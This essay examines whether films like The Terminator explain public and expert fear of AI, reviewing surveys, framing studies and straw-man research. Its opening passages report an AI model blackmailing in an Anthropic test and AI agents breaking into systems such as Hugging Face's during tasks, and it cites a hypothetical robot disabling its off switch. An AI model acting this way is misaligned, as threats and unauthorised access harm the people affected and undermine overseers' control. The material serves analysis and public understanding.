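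Anthropic thinks something similar happened with the blackmail. Kutasov and colleagues argue that safety training had not prepared Claude for such situations, so it treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and fell back on what it had learned about AI characters, most likely from science fiction. In a related test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. Training on new stories about well-behaved AI, none of them specifically about blackmail, reduced misbehaviour. Training on a larger collection that combined such stories with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, though this result doesn't show how much the stories contributed.

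The Next Web (2026) took this to mean that the blackmail was nothing mysterious, since the model had simply continued a familiar plot. That explanation does not necessarily make the threat less harmful, but it does weaken the blackmail test as evidence for Russell's argument, because a model that copies HAL need not have worked out that survival would help it achieve a goal. It also predicts that models will misbehave mainly when a situation resembles a story, whereas Russell's argument predicts that they will misbehave wherever breaking the rules helps with the task.

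The break-ins fit Russell's prediction better. They happened during long technical exercises in which nobody threatened to replace the model. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training had favoured completing the task, but say their evidence is indirect. Anthropic searched its training data for the source of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and did not find a single root cause.

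## Whether films are the source of public fear

Critics of AI warnings tend to worry more about what stories have taught the public than about what they teach language models. BBC's *AI threats* describes a British television interview with a researcher who had warned that AI might threaten humanity's existence. The presenter, who admitted having no experience of the subject, said, "I think of the Terminator, I think of Skynet". These critics say that if the public's fear comes from films, nobody else has a reason to share it. This debunking argument depends on the claim that films caused the fear, which researchers have tested several times.

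### How the debunking argument works

Technology Liberation Front's *Why the Endless Techno-Apocalyptica in Modern Sci-Fi?* (2022) contains a typical version of the argument that science fiction drives public fear of AI. It argues that the genre's persistent gloom about AI and robots "conditions the ground for public policy debates", and that rules based on hypothetical worst cases could slow or halt progress. An article on AI law makes a similar case at more length. It notes that computers and robots have been killing people on screen for decades, and cites social science research to argue that such stories encourage audiences to see AI negatively. It opposes a pause in AI development partly because people tend to prefer the status quo, which could make a pause hard to lift. It concludes that governments should account for the distorting influence of science fiction before making AI policy.

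In steps, the argument runs:

1. People fear AI because films show it as dangerous.
2. Films would show AI as dangerous even if it were safe, because a thriller needs a threat.
3. So people would fear AI even if it were safe.
4. So their fear is unjustified.

The argument is different from the genetic fallacy, the mistake of concluding that a belief is false because of where it came from. Suppose a man dreams that his boiler is leaking gas and wakes up convinced of it. His belief is unjustified, but the boiler could still be leaking, and he would have to check it to find out. Step 4 is likewise only the claim that the fear is unjustified. A critic who goes on to conclude that AI is safe commits the fallacy.

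Step 4 also requires that people have no other good reason for their fear. Someone who started worrying about AI after seeing a film in 1984 may since have read about the break-in at Hugging Face, which is a better reason to worry than the film.

Even when the argument succeeds, it justifies removing only the fear that films added. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman would put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 3 percent if she had never come across a story about AI, and that films have raised her estimate to 10 percent. Once she realises this, she should go back to 3 percent, not to zero. If films haven't affected her estimate, she should not change it. Governments that want to account for the influence of science fiction, as the law article recommends, therefore need to know how large that influence is.

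Other writers trace the same fear to different sources. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay that began as religious studies coursework, compares predictions of AI doom with religious narratives. Its author is 95 percent sure that the two are parallel and that this should count somewhat against the predictions, but doesn't know how much. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) groups fear of AI with earlier fears about overpopulation and global warming, and suggests that demand for technological apocalypses far exceeds supply. It accepts that each prediction has its own reasoning, which people should evaluate separately. Neither piece commits the genetic fallacy, but both weaken the case that films cause the fear. If people want to hear about the end of the world, *The Terminator* may be popular because of a fear they already had.

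### Shermer and the rustle in the grass

In December, Michael Shermer, who had argued in earlier articles that machines will not want to dominate, proposed a much older source for the public's fear. *AI Apocalypse Redux* (Shermer, 2026) begins with a run of alarming events in November. Microsoft and several large American banks had outages, the US aviation authority stopped flights nationwide, and the National Security Agency's classified network went down. In the same few days, a report claimed that Iran was planning a dirty-bomb attack on Washington. People began to wonder whether terrorists, a hostile state or "AI run amok" was behind it all.

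Shermer thinks evolution has made people prone to this kind of suspicion. He imagines Lucy, a small ancestor of ours on the African plains, hearing a rustle in the grass. Mistaking the wind for a predator (a false positive) does her little harm, but if she mistakes a predator for the wind (a false negative), she may be eaten. Those who assumed the worst were more likely to survive, so their descendants see patterns everywhere, such as the Virgin Mary in a grilled cheese sandwich. Shermer calls this tendency "patternicity". Pigeons show it too. When the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed them at random, they kept repeating whatever they had been doing at the time, such as turning in circles.

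This debunking argument has an advantage over the one about films because it doesn't depend on what anyone has watched. But suppose that one in 20 of the rustles Lucy hears is a predator. If she runs every time, her belief that a predator is there will be wrong 19 times out of 20. She is still right to run if being eaten is more than 20 times as bad as running away for nothing. The evolutionary explanation is therefore a reason to doubt anyone who is certain that AI will destroy humanity, but a much weaker reason to oppose a minor precaution.

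The tendency produces true alarms as well as false ones, so knowing about it doesn't tell anyone which kind a particular alarm is. Shermer addresses this for the November events by looking at their causes. A software bug, a surge in traffic and reduced server capacity brought down Microsoft's services. The flights stopped because a telecommunications network became overloaded during router upgrades. The psychology explains why people suspected a single culprit, but it took these findings to show that they were wrong. To debunk the fear of an AI catastrophe in the same way, a critic would first have to show that the core risk claim is mistaken.

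People who saw AI behind the news were partly right. According to Shermer, recent models let one person carry out attacks that used to require a team of specialists, which may be why so many hacks were happening at once. He sees this as a reason to build better defences, but does not think the separate accidents are a sign of approaching doom.

If Shermer is right about patternicity, step 1 of the argument about films needs changing. A three-million-year-old habit of suspecting hidden enemies would exist without Hollywood. Films might still have taught people to suspect machines in particular, but they would then be only part of the cause of public fear.

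### How the news presents AI

People who never watch science fiction can still come across it in the news, and some critics blame journalists for spreading it. Researchers who study such influence often use the idea of a frame. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) quotes a 1993 definition by the communication scholar Robert Entman, in which framing an issue means selecting some aspects of it and making them more salient, in a way that promotes a particular view of what the problem is, what caused it, who is to blame or what to do about it. A report that OpenAI's model had "gone rogue" and one that OpenAI had failed to secure its tests could both be accurate accounts of the Hugging Face break-in, but they suggest different problems and remedies.

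Two frames are especially common in reports about new technology. The social progress frame presents a technology as a way to solve problems and improve lives. The Pandora's box frame, sometimes called "Frankenstein's monster", presents it as out of control and heading for disaster. A frame isn't quite the same as an opinion for or against a technology. For example, journalists might frame AI as a matter of public accountability to support either government research for national security or a ban on police use of facial recognition.

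If journalists had frightened the public, news about AI would probably be mostly negative. One team of researchers used the term "Terminator Syndrome" for the belief that the news is mostly negative and that pictures from the film are to blame for public concern. They worried that this belief would discourage AI scientists from talking to journalists. The team used Google's sentiment-analysis software to score the tone of news published between 1956 and 2018, and the results did not support the belief. But the software measures how positive or negative the wording is, so it may not score a calmly worded article about human extinction as negative.

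People who read the articles themselves reached a similar result for a later period. *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues, 2022) examined 114 stories from major American newspapers and broadcasters between March and October 2020. It found a good deal of alarm, with the Pandora's box frame in 33 percent of stories, but the more hopeful social progress frame appeared in 55 percent.

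Complaints about robots in the news are often about the illustrations rather than the text. In *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?*, Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues examined 818 images from articles about AI in six German newspapers and magazines, comparing 2019 with the year after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. People made up about 45 percent of the things pictured in both periods, usually because the article was about them. Robots fell from 16 percent to 7 percent, while computers rose from 9 percent to 13 percent. The researchers suspect that journalists who had used ChatGPT began to think of AI as a program rather than a humanoid robot. Almost all the robots pictured in the later period still looked human.

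The German study covered only serious national publications. By contrast, according to Leidecker-Sandmann and colleagues, an automated analysis of images on the website AI Topics found that robots were the most common type of image and became more common between 2015 and 2019. Hilden reports in *How new science fiction could help us improve AI* that when the Future of Life Institute began talking about AI risk, every article about its work featured the Terminator. That memory may be exaggerated, but it doesn't contradict the German figures. Articles about the risk of extinction are a small share of all articles about AI, so editors could put a Terminator on most of them without much effect on the total.

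News reports of harm from AI are mostly about harms other than machines escaping human control. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, used a language model to classify the harms in 12,385 articles from six countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. An article could count in several categories. Of the articles from the United States, 37 percent mentioned social, economic or environmental harm, and 31 percent mentioned malicious use, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. Only 20 percent mentioned failures and limitations of AI systems themselves, a category that includes both chatbots with weak safeguards and machines that escape control.

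There were some differences between publications that the average does not show. In reporting on AI safety, right-wing American outlets focused on dangerous abilities that could cause mass harm or extinction, while left-wing outlets focused on systems that did not work well enough. Readers of the right-wing outlets would have seen the core risk claim more often within that topic, though probably as a warning about real systems rather than as a film plot. The sample excluded paywalled articles, so it provides little evidence about what subscribers read.

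Until at least late 2024, the news did not regularly feature killer robots. All of these samples end well before Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic, and coverage may be very different now. They also don't measure how the coverage affected readers' opinions, which would take an experiment or a survey.

### What happened when people saw Skynet

Bingaman and colleagues ran their experiment in March 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. They gave 1,936 American adults a short definition of AI. At random, some also read that AI could improve lives and solve many of the world's problems, some read that it "could spell the end of humanity", some read both statements and some read neither. The researchers varied the pictures separately. Some participants saw none, and others saw one of three sets:

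- an Amazon speaker and the logo of Apple's Siri
- two friendly-looking personal robots
- the Skynet logo and a Terminator, with Ultron, the murderous AI from an *Avengers* film

Participants then said how much they supported developing AI, publicly funding research and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores meaning more support for AI.

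The pictures made no significant difference on their own. The text mattered slightly. People who read the hopeful statement averaged 2.59 and those who read the alarming one averaged 2.41, but neither group differed significantly from people who read no statement, who averaged 2.50.

The pictures did have an effect in combination with the text. Support was lowest, at 2.22, among people who saw Skynet and Ultron with the alarming statement, and highest, at 2.70, among those who saw Siri and the Amazon speaker with the hopeful one. That gap of about half a point is between the two most extreme of 16 groups, so it exaggerates the effect. The combination of text and picture accounted for only about 1 percent of the variation in people's answers. The researchers suggest that people didn't know what to conclude from a picture alone, and that a matching sentence helped them interpret it.

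This result is evidence against the idea that a picture of the Terminator is enough to turn people against AI, but it is much weaker evidence about the influence of the films themselves. By 2020 *The Terminator* was 36 years old, and the people who saw no pictures had lived in the same culture as everyone else. The experiment could therefore measure only the effect of one more reminder, not the effect of decades of films. It also measured support for AI in general, and a person can support AI research while fearing a catastrophe.

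### The "killer robots" label

Campaigners for a treaty against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision, call them "killer robots". Their opponents accuse them of using science fiction to frighten the public. The political scientist Charli Carpenter tested this in a survey of 1,000 Americans, which she described on the blog Duck of Minerva. She asked half of them about "autonomous weapons" and the other half about "killer robots". The wording made almost no difference. Most people opposed the weapons under either name, and nearly 40 percent of the sample opposed them strongly.

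Carpenter later examined the influence of films more directly with Kevin Young, another political scientist, and they summarised their results for Good Authority. They asked 1,000 Americans which well-known science-fiction films and series they had seen. Half answered this question before giving their opinion of autonomous weapons and half answered it afterwards, so only the first half had just been reminded of films. Neither this reminder nor the "killer robots" label had a significant effect on opinions in the sample as a whole.

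People who had seen a great many science-fiction films were more likely to oppose the weapons, and their opposition was stronger still if the question about films came first. Keen viewers could differ from other people in many ways, so the first finding doesn't prove that films caused their opposition. But the order of the questions was random, which makes it more likely that thinking about films did affect the fans. Young and Carpenter found this effect only among the most devoted fans, who are a small part of the population.

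When people explained in their own words why they feared letting machines decide whom to kill, few mentioned science fiction. They gave moral, philosophical and tactical reasons. People don't always know what has influenced them, but a critic can still examine these reasons on their merits. Both surveys predate ChatGPT and concern weapons that people would deliberately build to kill, which someone can fear without thinking that a machine might turn against its makers.

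### Science-fiction viewers over six months

At the start of the survey that contained the Skynet experiment, Brewer and colleagues asked people for the first thing that came to mind when they thought about AI. About half gave a general answer such as "robots" or "computers". Thirteen percent mentioned a Pandora's box danger, such as the loss of jobs or privacy, and 9 percent mentioned social progress. Eleven percent mentioned science fiction, though only 35 of the 1,936 people named *The Terminator* or Skynet.

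If films were the main source of people's fears, those who mentioned a film should often have mentioned a danger too. Only 1 percent mentioned both, about what one would expect if the two were unrelated. Many people typed only a word or two, so some who typed "Terminator" may have meant that AI is frightening. But people who mentioned science fiction were no less supportive of AI than others, whereas those who mentioned a danger were clearly less supportive. Many of them therefore seem to have typed "Terminator" simply because AI reminded them of it.

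Six months later, the researchers interviewed 1,205 of the same people again. How much science fiction someone watched did not by itself predict how their support for AI had changed, but it did in combination with other habits. The table shows the predicted scores, on the same scale from 0 to 4.

| Other habit | Seldom watches science fiction | Watches science fiction regularly |
|---|---|---|
| Seldom follows technology news | 2.33 | 2.40 |
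| Regularly follows technology news | 2.30 | 2.89 |
| Seldom talks about technology | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Regularly talks about technology | 2.48 | 1.77 |

Fans who followed technology news became more favourable to AI, while fans who often talked about technology became much less favourable. The researchers suggest that hopeful news made menacing films seem exaggerated, and that conversation made fans less favourable because an evil computer is more fun to talk about than a helpful one. They tested neither explanation. The combinations together explained less than one additional percentage point of the differences between people, so their importance is easy to overstate. But the results count against a simple version of step 1, because watching science fiction was associated with more support for AI in one group and less in another.

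*A Survey of Beliefs and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence* (Santos, Silva and colleagues, 2023) discusses an earlier survey that found a significant relationship between people's beliefs about AI in entertainment and their beliefs about real AI. Films may have shaped those beliefs, but the same relationship would appear if people who already distrusted AI paid more attention to stories about dangerous AI.

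### Picturing a future and expecting it

Surveys can show whether exposure to science fiction is correlated with opinions about AI, but they provide little information about how people use films when they think. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, interviewed 60 university students in Budapest, none of them studying science or engineering. Half the interviews took place in 2021 and 2022, before ChatGPT's release, and the other half in 2024 and 2025. They asked each student to imagine a very bad and a very good future with AI and robots, however unlikely, and separately asked what the student expected to happen.

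Films came up in nearly all the bad futures the students imagined. One student, asked to describe such a future, replied, "Like the Matrix!" Fifty of the 60 students mentioned science fiction unprompted at some point. Only eight said it had not influenced them, though seven of those eight had mentioned it. The students found good futures harder to describe. They hoped for better healthcare and machines that did the washing-up, but few could say how society would be different. Vicsek and Pinter call this an "imagination gap" and attribute it to a shortage of hopeful stories.

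The students expected something much milder. Six of them called science fiction entirely unrealistic and two called it highly realistic. Most of the rest thought that films exaggerate real problems; one said "they all have a little bit of truth in them" but are "terribly amplified". They tended to place anything resembling a film plot 100 or 200 years away. One student first thought of *The Matrix* and *Blade Runner*, but on reflection she decided that things wouldn't happen like that.

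This distinction between picturing a future and expecting it weakens the debunking argument, which is about what people believe. Films may show people what a catastrophe would look like without convincing them that one is coming. But films could still influence that belief somewhat. A student who starts with a robot uprising and scales it down to something more plausible might not scale it down far enough, or might never think of a danger that no film has shown. Interviews can't reveal what the student would have expected without the films.

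The figure of 50 students out of 60 also makes science fiction look more important than the 11 percent in the American survey did, partly because the questions differed. The Americans gave their first thought about AI, often in a single word. The students talked for at least half an hour, and the interviewer had asked them to imagine the worst, for which Hollywood is an obvious source.

Students interviewed after ChatGPT's release relied less on films than those interviewed before it. Many in the earlier group had never used anything more advanced than Siri, and science fiction was often their main source of ideas about AI. The later group had used ChatGPT and similar programs, and talked more about misinformation, jobs and unfair decisions. Using these programs didn't reassure everyone, since some thought the films seemed less far-fetched now that a machine could hold a conversation. The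 students in both groups were young, educated and from one city, so the proportions may well be different among other people.

One student said, "I haven't seen Terminator, and even I am influenced by it." The story had reached people like him through jokes, memes and conversation. If this is common, the American surveys may underestimate the influence of films, because the non-viewers they compare with viewers also know the plot.

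Vicsek and Pinter also found that a few students had reacted against the films. These students thought the stories so one-sided that they had come to view AI more favourably, which Vicsek and Pinter call a boomerang effect. If exaggerated films are a bad reason to think AI dangerous, they are an equally bad reason to think it safe, so a debunking argument applies to these students as much as to the fearful ones. Vicsek and Pinter add that people may dismiss real concerns about AI because those concerns resemble film plots. Columnists who respond to a warning about AI by bringing up Skynet seem to be doing this.

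### How far films explain the fear

Films are a poor explanation for much of what worries people about AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, finds that concern focuses on lost jobs, privacy and loss of control. In one international survey, 53 percent of people thought AI would destroy more jobs than it created. In another survey that the review cites, 12 percent feared a catastrophic outcome from advanced AI. Films like *The Terminator* may contribute to the fear of catastrophe, but *The Terminator* has very little to do with job losses.

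Concern about AI also varies with things other than films. In a large survey of American adults, Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen (2025), in *Trust, Experience, and Innovation*, found that concern was related to gender, trust in science, whether people had used a language model such as ChatGPT, and whether they preferred precaution to unrestricted innovation. Because a preference for precaution is a view about how to act under uncertainty, someone who holds it could worry about AI without thinking a disaster likely. Showing that films are unrealistic would not answer that concern.

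Step 1 of the debunking argument is therefore true only in a weak form. Films have given people shared images of AI going wrong, which come to mind quickly and make bad futures easier to describe than good ones. They may also have hardened the opinions of some devoted fans. But the studies don't show that films are the main reason the public fears AI, and the best experiments found no general effect from reminding people of these films. *The Social Impact of AI and Robot Representations in Science Fiction*, a Hungarian review of research published up to 2025, similarly finds that science fiction serves as a cultural frame of reference, and that its effect on ordinary people is complex and depends heavily on context.

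The lasting effect of growing up with these stories is still unknown, because nobody can run an experiment on a generation that has never heard of killer robots. A critic who believes the effect is large may be right, but can't cite the existing studies as proof.

The research is also becoming less relevant. The experiments with Skynet and "killer robots" and the six-month survey all took place when few people had used a capable AI system. Since then, more than a billion people have used one, and the news has reported real break-ins by AI agents. Even if someone proved that films caused most of the public's fear in 2020, people in late 2026 would have other reasons for it. Some of those reasons are poor, such as having seen Coxon's post many times, but they don't come from films.

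### Why expert concern needs a separate explanation

Many people now worry about AI because experts have told them to. Films may have made them more willing to listen, but whether their fear is justified depends mostly on whether the experts are reliable. Debunking the public's fear then requires debunking the experts' fear. Studies of American adults and Hungarian students can't support such an argument, because they sampled ordinary people rather than experts.

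Drezner points out that experts turn to fiction too, and *Jurassic Park* has come up in discussions of AI. He adds that people don't seem to process fiction and fact in fundamentally different ways. The BBC reported that the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement on extinction risk, used Pixar's *WALL-E* to illustrate one of the dangers. In that film, people have become idle and helpless because machines do everything for them. The example shows that the organisation used a film to explain a danger, not that it learned of the danger from the film.

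The film explanation might fit experts better than the public. Young and Carpenter found an effect only among devoted science fiction fans, and many AI researchers may well be such fans. A survey could test this by asking researchers how much science fiction they read and watched when they were young and how likely they think a catastrophe is. If the fans gave much higher estimates than colleagues with the same expertise, critics would have some evidence for their argument.

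Films can't easily explain why experts disagree, though. Yann LeCun has written about both HAL and Skynet, and he thinks the danger is negligible. *Why They Disagree* compares his reasoning on the *Lex Fridman Podcast* with that of Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence. Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable and agree about what AI can do now, but they disagree about how fast it will improve and whether people could recover from a failure.

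LeCun expects everyone to have a personal AI assistant that blocks manipulation by other AI systems, much as a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that permanent safety would require the most complex software ever written to run for a century or more without a single bug. The podcast guests' disputes about extinction arose mainly from different forecasts and different beliefs about causes. The study covers only the reasons people gave, and its authors point out that these may not be the ones that persuaded them. Yampolskiy, for example, may have first become uneasy while watching a film and found his arguments later.

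That would matter if the only reason to accept Yampolskiy's conclusion were that he believes it, because listeners would then need to know whether he formed his view reliably. But anyone who has followed the argument about bugs can judge it without knowing about his childhood. Similarly, an engineer who took up bridge inspection because a disaster film frightened her may be right that a bridge is about to fall, and others can check by examining the bridge.

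## How to keep the fictional and the real claims apart

People can judge an argument about AI on its merits only if they hear the argument itself and not a film version of it. Critics, advocates and journalists all influence which version people hear. But critics may see little reason to stop citing *The Terminator* if the comparison persuades readers.

### Whether straw men persuade

Bizer, Kozak and Holterman published one of the first experiments on straw man arguments in 2009. Younis (2026) reports in *(Mis)representing the Opposition and Rhetorical Success* that they asked people to read statements from two invented candidates for public office and choose between them. For some participants, one statement contained a straw man. The researchers told some participants that the election was in their own state and others that it was in a distant one.

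In a study by Bizer and colleagues, a candidate's use of a straw man made no difference overall. It helped the candidate only among people who thought the election was far away, and it worked better on people who like to make up their minds quickly. The researchers concluded that a straw man is most persuasive when people have little reason to read carefully.

If the same is true of AI, the *Terminator* argument should be most persuasive to readers who already think a takeover has nothing to do with them. Those readers are also the least likely to look up what the other side said.

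In experiments by Schumann, Zufferey and Oswald (2019), people accepted a straw man more readily when it distorted an opponent's argument than when it distorted the opponent's conclusion. Critics who bring up Skynet usually distort the argument. They correctly report that advocates fear a catastrophe, but give the wrong reason for the fear. Even so, people in these experiments and a later set agreed less with speakers who used a straw man than with speakers who argued fairly. *Do People Perceive the Disagreement in Straw Man Fallacies?* (Schumann, 2022) found that readers easily saw that someone using a straw man disagreed with the target, though this doesn't mean they noticed the distortion.

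Younis tested whether misrepresenting an opponent damages a speaker's reputation. In three experiments with 200 people each, participants read conversations about which of two charities deserved a donation. One speaker gave two arguments for the first charity. The other restated those arguments accurately, misrepresented them or ignored them, and then gave the same argument for the second charity in every version. The table shows how the second speaker's ratings differed from those of a speaker who ignored the arguments.

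| Rating, from 1 to 7 | Misrepresented the arguments | Restated them accurately |
|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | −0.35 | +0.04 (not significant) |
| Reasonableness | −0.67 | +0.07 (not significant) |
| Persuasiveness | +0.03 (not significant) | +0.17 (not significant) |

In one study, misrepresenting an opponent made speakers seem less honest and less reasonable, but no less persuasive. Participants could read the opponent's actual words, and a separate group had already rated the distortions as inaccurate. A newspaper columnist who misrepresents an argument probably loses less credibility, because most readers never see the original.

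Charities also arouse less party loyalty than politics does. In *Fallacies and biases* (Seremeta, Flecken and Andone, 2024), the researchers asked participants to ignore their own opinions and rate political arguments out of 10. Participants rated straw men 0.85 points lower than other counterarguments, but they rated arguments from their own side 3.66 points higher than arguments from the other side. A straw man from their own side averaged 6.0, while a fair counterargument from the other side averaged 3.1. When participants explained their ratings, they pointed out the straw man less than half the time. A critic who writes for sympathetic readers can therefore expect few of them to object.

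### When people believe a straw man of their own view

A straw man usually doesn't fool the person it misrepresents, but Stevens argues in *Fooling the Victim* (2021) that it can. She imagines Susan, who leaves her job in the early 1970s because of what people would later call sexual harassment. Susan has no name for it, so she gives her father a confused account of what happened. He replies that every job has annoying people. Unable to describe her experience more clearly, Susan accepts his version, agrees that it was a poor reason to leave and asks for her job back.

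Susan gives up instead of defending the distorted version, and her father's account replaces her own reasons in her mind. Stevens thinks the same can happen to people who once had a good argument but have forgotten part of it. Stevens's cases are invented, so they show how this could happen but not how often it does.

A similar case could arise with AI. A man hears a talk about instrumental goals and comes away worried. Two years later he remembers the worry but not the reasoning. When his sister points out that computers don't hate anyone, he concludes that his worry must have come from a film.

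AI experts may be vulnerable too. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey of 111 of them. Sixty-three percent had never heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that systems with very different goals would pursue the same intermediate goals, or knew little more than the name. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe. Ignorance might explain their lack of concern, but people who aren't worried also have less reason to read about the subject. Only about one in ten of the people Field contacted replied.

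A friendly listener can do the same damage as a hostile one. In another of Stevens's examples, a sympathetic friend tries to understand Susan's story by comparing it with her own experience of annoying classmates, and they reach the same wrong conclusion together. When someone expresses a vague fear of AI, a listener should therefore ask what that person expects to happen before summarizing the fear as Skynet.

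### Correcting the film version

For years, psychologists warned against repeating a myth to correct it. People tend to believe familiar statements, so the psychologists feared that a correction might spread the myth. Advocates who refuse to mention *The Terminator* may have the same worry.

Later research suggests that the danger is small. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (Ecker, Lewandowsky and Chadwick, 2020) reports three experiments with 1,718 people, using false claims that were new to them. The results varied somewhat, but people who read a correction did not end up with stronger misconceptions than people who had seen neither the claim nor the correction, even when they were tested a week later.

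*The Debunking Handbook 2020*, by Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues, turns research of this kind into practical advice. It tells readers not to avoid correcting a falsehood for fear of strengthening it. It recommends giving the fact, mentioning the myth once and then explaining why the myth is misleading. One mention just before the correction helps people change their minds, while needless repetition can make the myth seem true. The correct explanation should account for as much as the myth did without being more complicated.

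An advocate could follow this format in four sentences:

People who warn about AI fear a system that is more capable than we are and has a goal that conflicts with ours. Such a system could pursue its goal without hating us, just as a chess program plays to win without feeling anything about its opponent. People who think it would have to hate us are confusing having a goal with having a feeling.

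The opening sentence reports what people fear without saying they are right. This matters because the handbook's advice is for correcting false statements. It applies to "Advocates think AI will hate us," which is mostly false. But "AI will stay under human control" is a disputed prediction, and nobody knows enough to correct it as a myth.

The real claim is harder to state simply than the fictional one. "A machine that hates people" is five words, but instrumental goals take longer to describe. Stuart Russell's robot that disables its off switch so it can fetch the coffee is about as short as an accurate example can be.

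Psychologists also recommend warning people that they are about to hear something misleading. Before a debate about AI, for example, a teacher could tell students to ask whether each objection would still work if nobody had made a film about killer machines. The teacher should add that a frightening film is no evidence of danger either, so that the warning protects students from both sides' mistakes.

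An advance warning should describe the mistake without mentioning who is likely to make it. According to the handbook, corrections work best when people are suspicious of a source or its motives, so reminding an audience that Nvidia sells chips or that Anthropic benefits from looking responsible could strengthen a correction. But people who distrust a speaker may also reject the speaker's good arguments.

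### Three replies to "That's just *The Terminator*"

Suppose an interviewer asks an advocate whether she is describing the plot of *The Terminator*. She could answer in one of these ways:

- **Deny the likeness.** "No, it's nothing like the film."
- **Accept the outline and drop the trappings.** "Partly. In the film, people build a machine more capable than they are and try to switch it off too late. That part worries me. The robots and the time travel don't."
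- **Leave the film unmentioned.** "I'm worried that AI may become more capable than people while pursuing goals that conflict with ours."

The denial is a quick way to tell listeners not to picture a man with a shotgun. But it is partly untrue, which is why the blogger skluug considered it dishonest. It also fails by the handbook's standard, because it removes one explanation of the danger without offering another. A narrower denial, such as "No, it doesn't need robots", would be true but would still offer no replacement explanation.

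Accepting the film's outline gives listeners a story they already know and tells them which part to keep. But they may remember the wrong part, since a metal skeleton is easier to remember than a failed shutdown. The interviewer might also cut the answer after "Partly". An advocate who expects heavy editing should put the serious claim first and the film second.

Leaving the film out works well if nobody has mentioned it. The 2023 statement on extinction risk did this, comparing AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and it drew worldwide attention. Younis's results also mildly support this approach, since speakers who ignored the other side's arguments seemed no less trustworthy than those who restated them. But someone who has just been asked about *The Terminator* and doesn't mention it may seem evasive, and listeners who already have the film in mind will keep thinking of it.

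An advocate should therefore state the claim without mentioning the film unless someone else brings it up. If an interviewer or a critic does, the advocate should briefly say what the film gets right and then explain the claim without it.

Nobody seems to have compared these replies in an experiment, so this advice relies on research about other subjects. Researchers could test it fairly easily by showing people the same interview with different answers, then asking them what the advocate thinks could go wrong. The best reply would be the one that left the most people able to explain the core risk claim, whether or not they believed it.

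### What researchers have tested on AI

Some experiments do use messages about AI, although they address other questions. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of humanlike wording on 815 Americans. Some read that nobody fully understands how large language models "think and make the decisions they do", while others read that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". The wording had little or no immediate effect on their views about losing control of AI or about its effects on jobs and society.

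Another 97 participants read articles warning that AI could cause a catastrophe. Their views changed substantially, and they used more humanlike language when they described a chatbot afterwards. The results suggest that what a message claims matters more than whether it uses words like "think". Dropping a reference to a film could still make a difference, because the reference brings in the film's whole plot. The researchers also measured only immediate effects, and years of reading about machines that think might have a larger effect.

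Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested which warnings might move people to political action. Among 1,063 people, messages about jobs and children did best. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests these reasons:

- People avoid thinking about their own deaths.
- They underestimate how fast exponential growth can be.
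- They find it hard to engage with a danger unlike anything they have experienced.

The paper adds that films help audiences understand catastrophic risks, but can also make an AI takeover seem a matter for "superhero villains" rather than serious policy. Even so, it credits *The Day After* (1983), a fictional film about nuclear war, with raising public concern. Its explanation is that many viewers remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War, whereas nobody has lived through an AI takeover.

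Trippenbach and colleagues want the public to demand regulation, so they measured how well messages mobilise people rather than how well people understand them. A campaigner who talks only about jobs may win more support for regulation but will leave the core risk claim unexplained. The results also predate Jacob Coxon's resignation, which soon led politicians to discuss a pause and a ban. A warning about extinction can evidently get a response when an insider resigns to make it, even if the same warning does badly in a message test.

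*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) provides less direct evidence. It surveyed the audience before and after a book talk at Harvard in March. People who go to such a talk are probably more interested in the subject than most, and the survey can't show which of the speaker's arguments caused any change in their views.

In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) help explain why the serious version of AI risk is hard to get across. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals. One of the main disputes they found was whether AI is a passive tool or something like a humanlike mind. They warn that nuanced positions are hard to promote because people fall back on a familiar frame.

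The core risk claim fits neither frame well because it concerns a system that pursues goals, unlike a hammer, but may have no feelings, unlike a person. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool may find the claim absurd, and someone who thinks of AI as a mind may read hatred or ambition into it. Anthis and colleagues didn't test any messages, and their data end in 2024, before AI agents were common. People who have since watched an agent work on its own for hours may find it easier to imagine something between a tool and a person.

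### What critics can do

Critics can avoid most of these problems by naming the version they reject, citing someone who holds the strong version, and saying which premise fails. Many public remarks do none of this. Swoboda and colleagues mention that Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, was sceptical of many speculative and somewhat futuristic predictions about AI's abilities. He may have been right about many of them, but his listeners couldn't tell which ones he meant.

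Bostrom and Russell, for example, are good sources for the strong version because each has set it out at length. The philosopher Daniel Dennett recommends restating an opponent's position so clearly and fairly that the opponent would have no complaint. A critic can check a summary by sending it to the opponent before publishing it.

A fair summary alone is unlikely to help the critic much, since Younis found no benefit from one. But Younis cites earlier research, on other subjects, in which messages that stated and refuted an opposing argument were more credible and persuasive than messages that left it out. If this is also true of AI, critics who answer Russell directly should persuade more people than critics who ignore him.

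Several common objections need no film:

- "Developers can correct a system's goals as problems appear" denies that a serious conflict between its goals and ours would last.
- "Operators would notice in time" denies that a dangerous system could hide what it was doing.
- "AI depends on people for chips and electricity" denies that it could manage without our cooperation.

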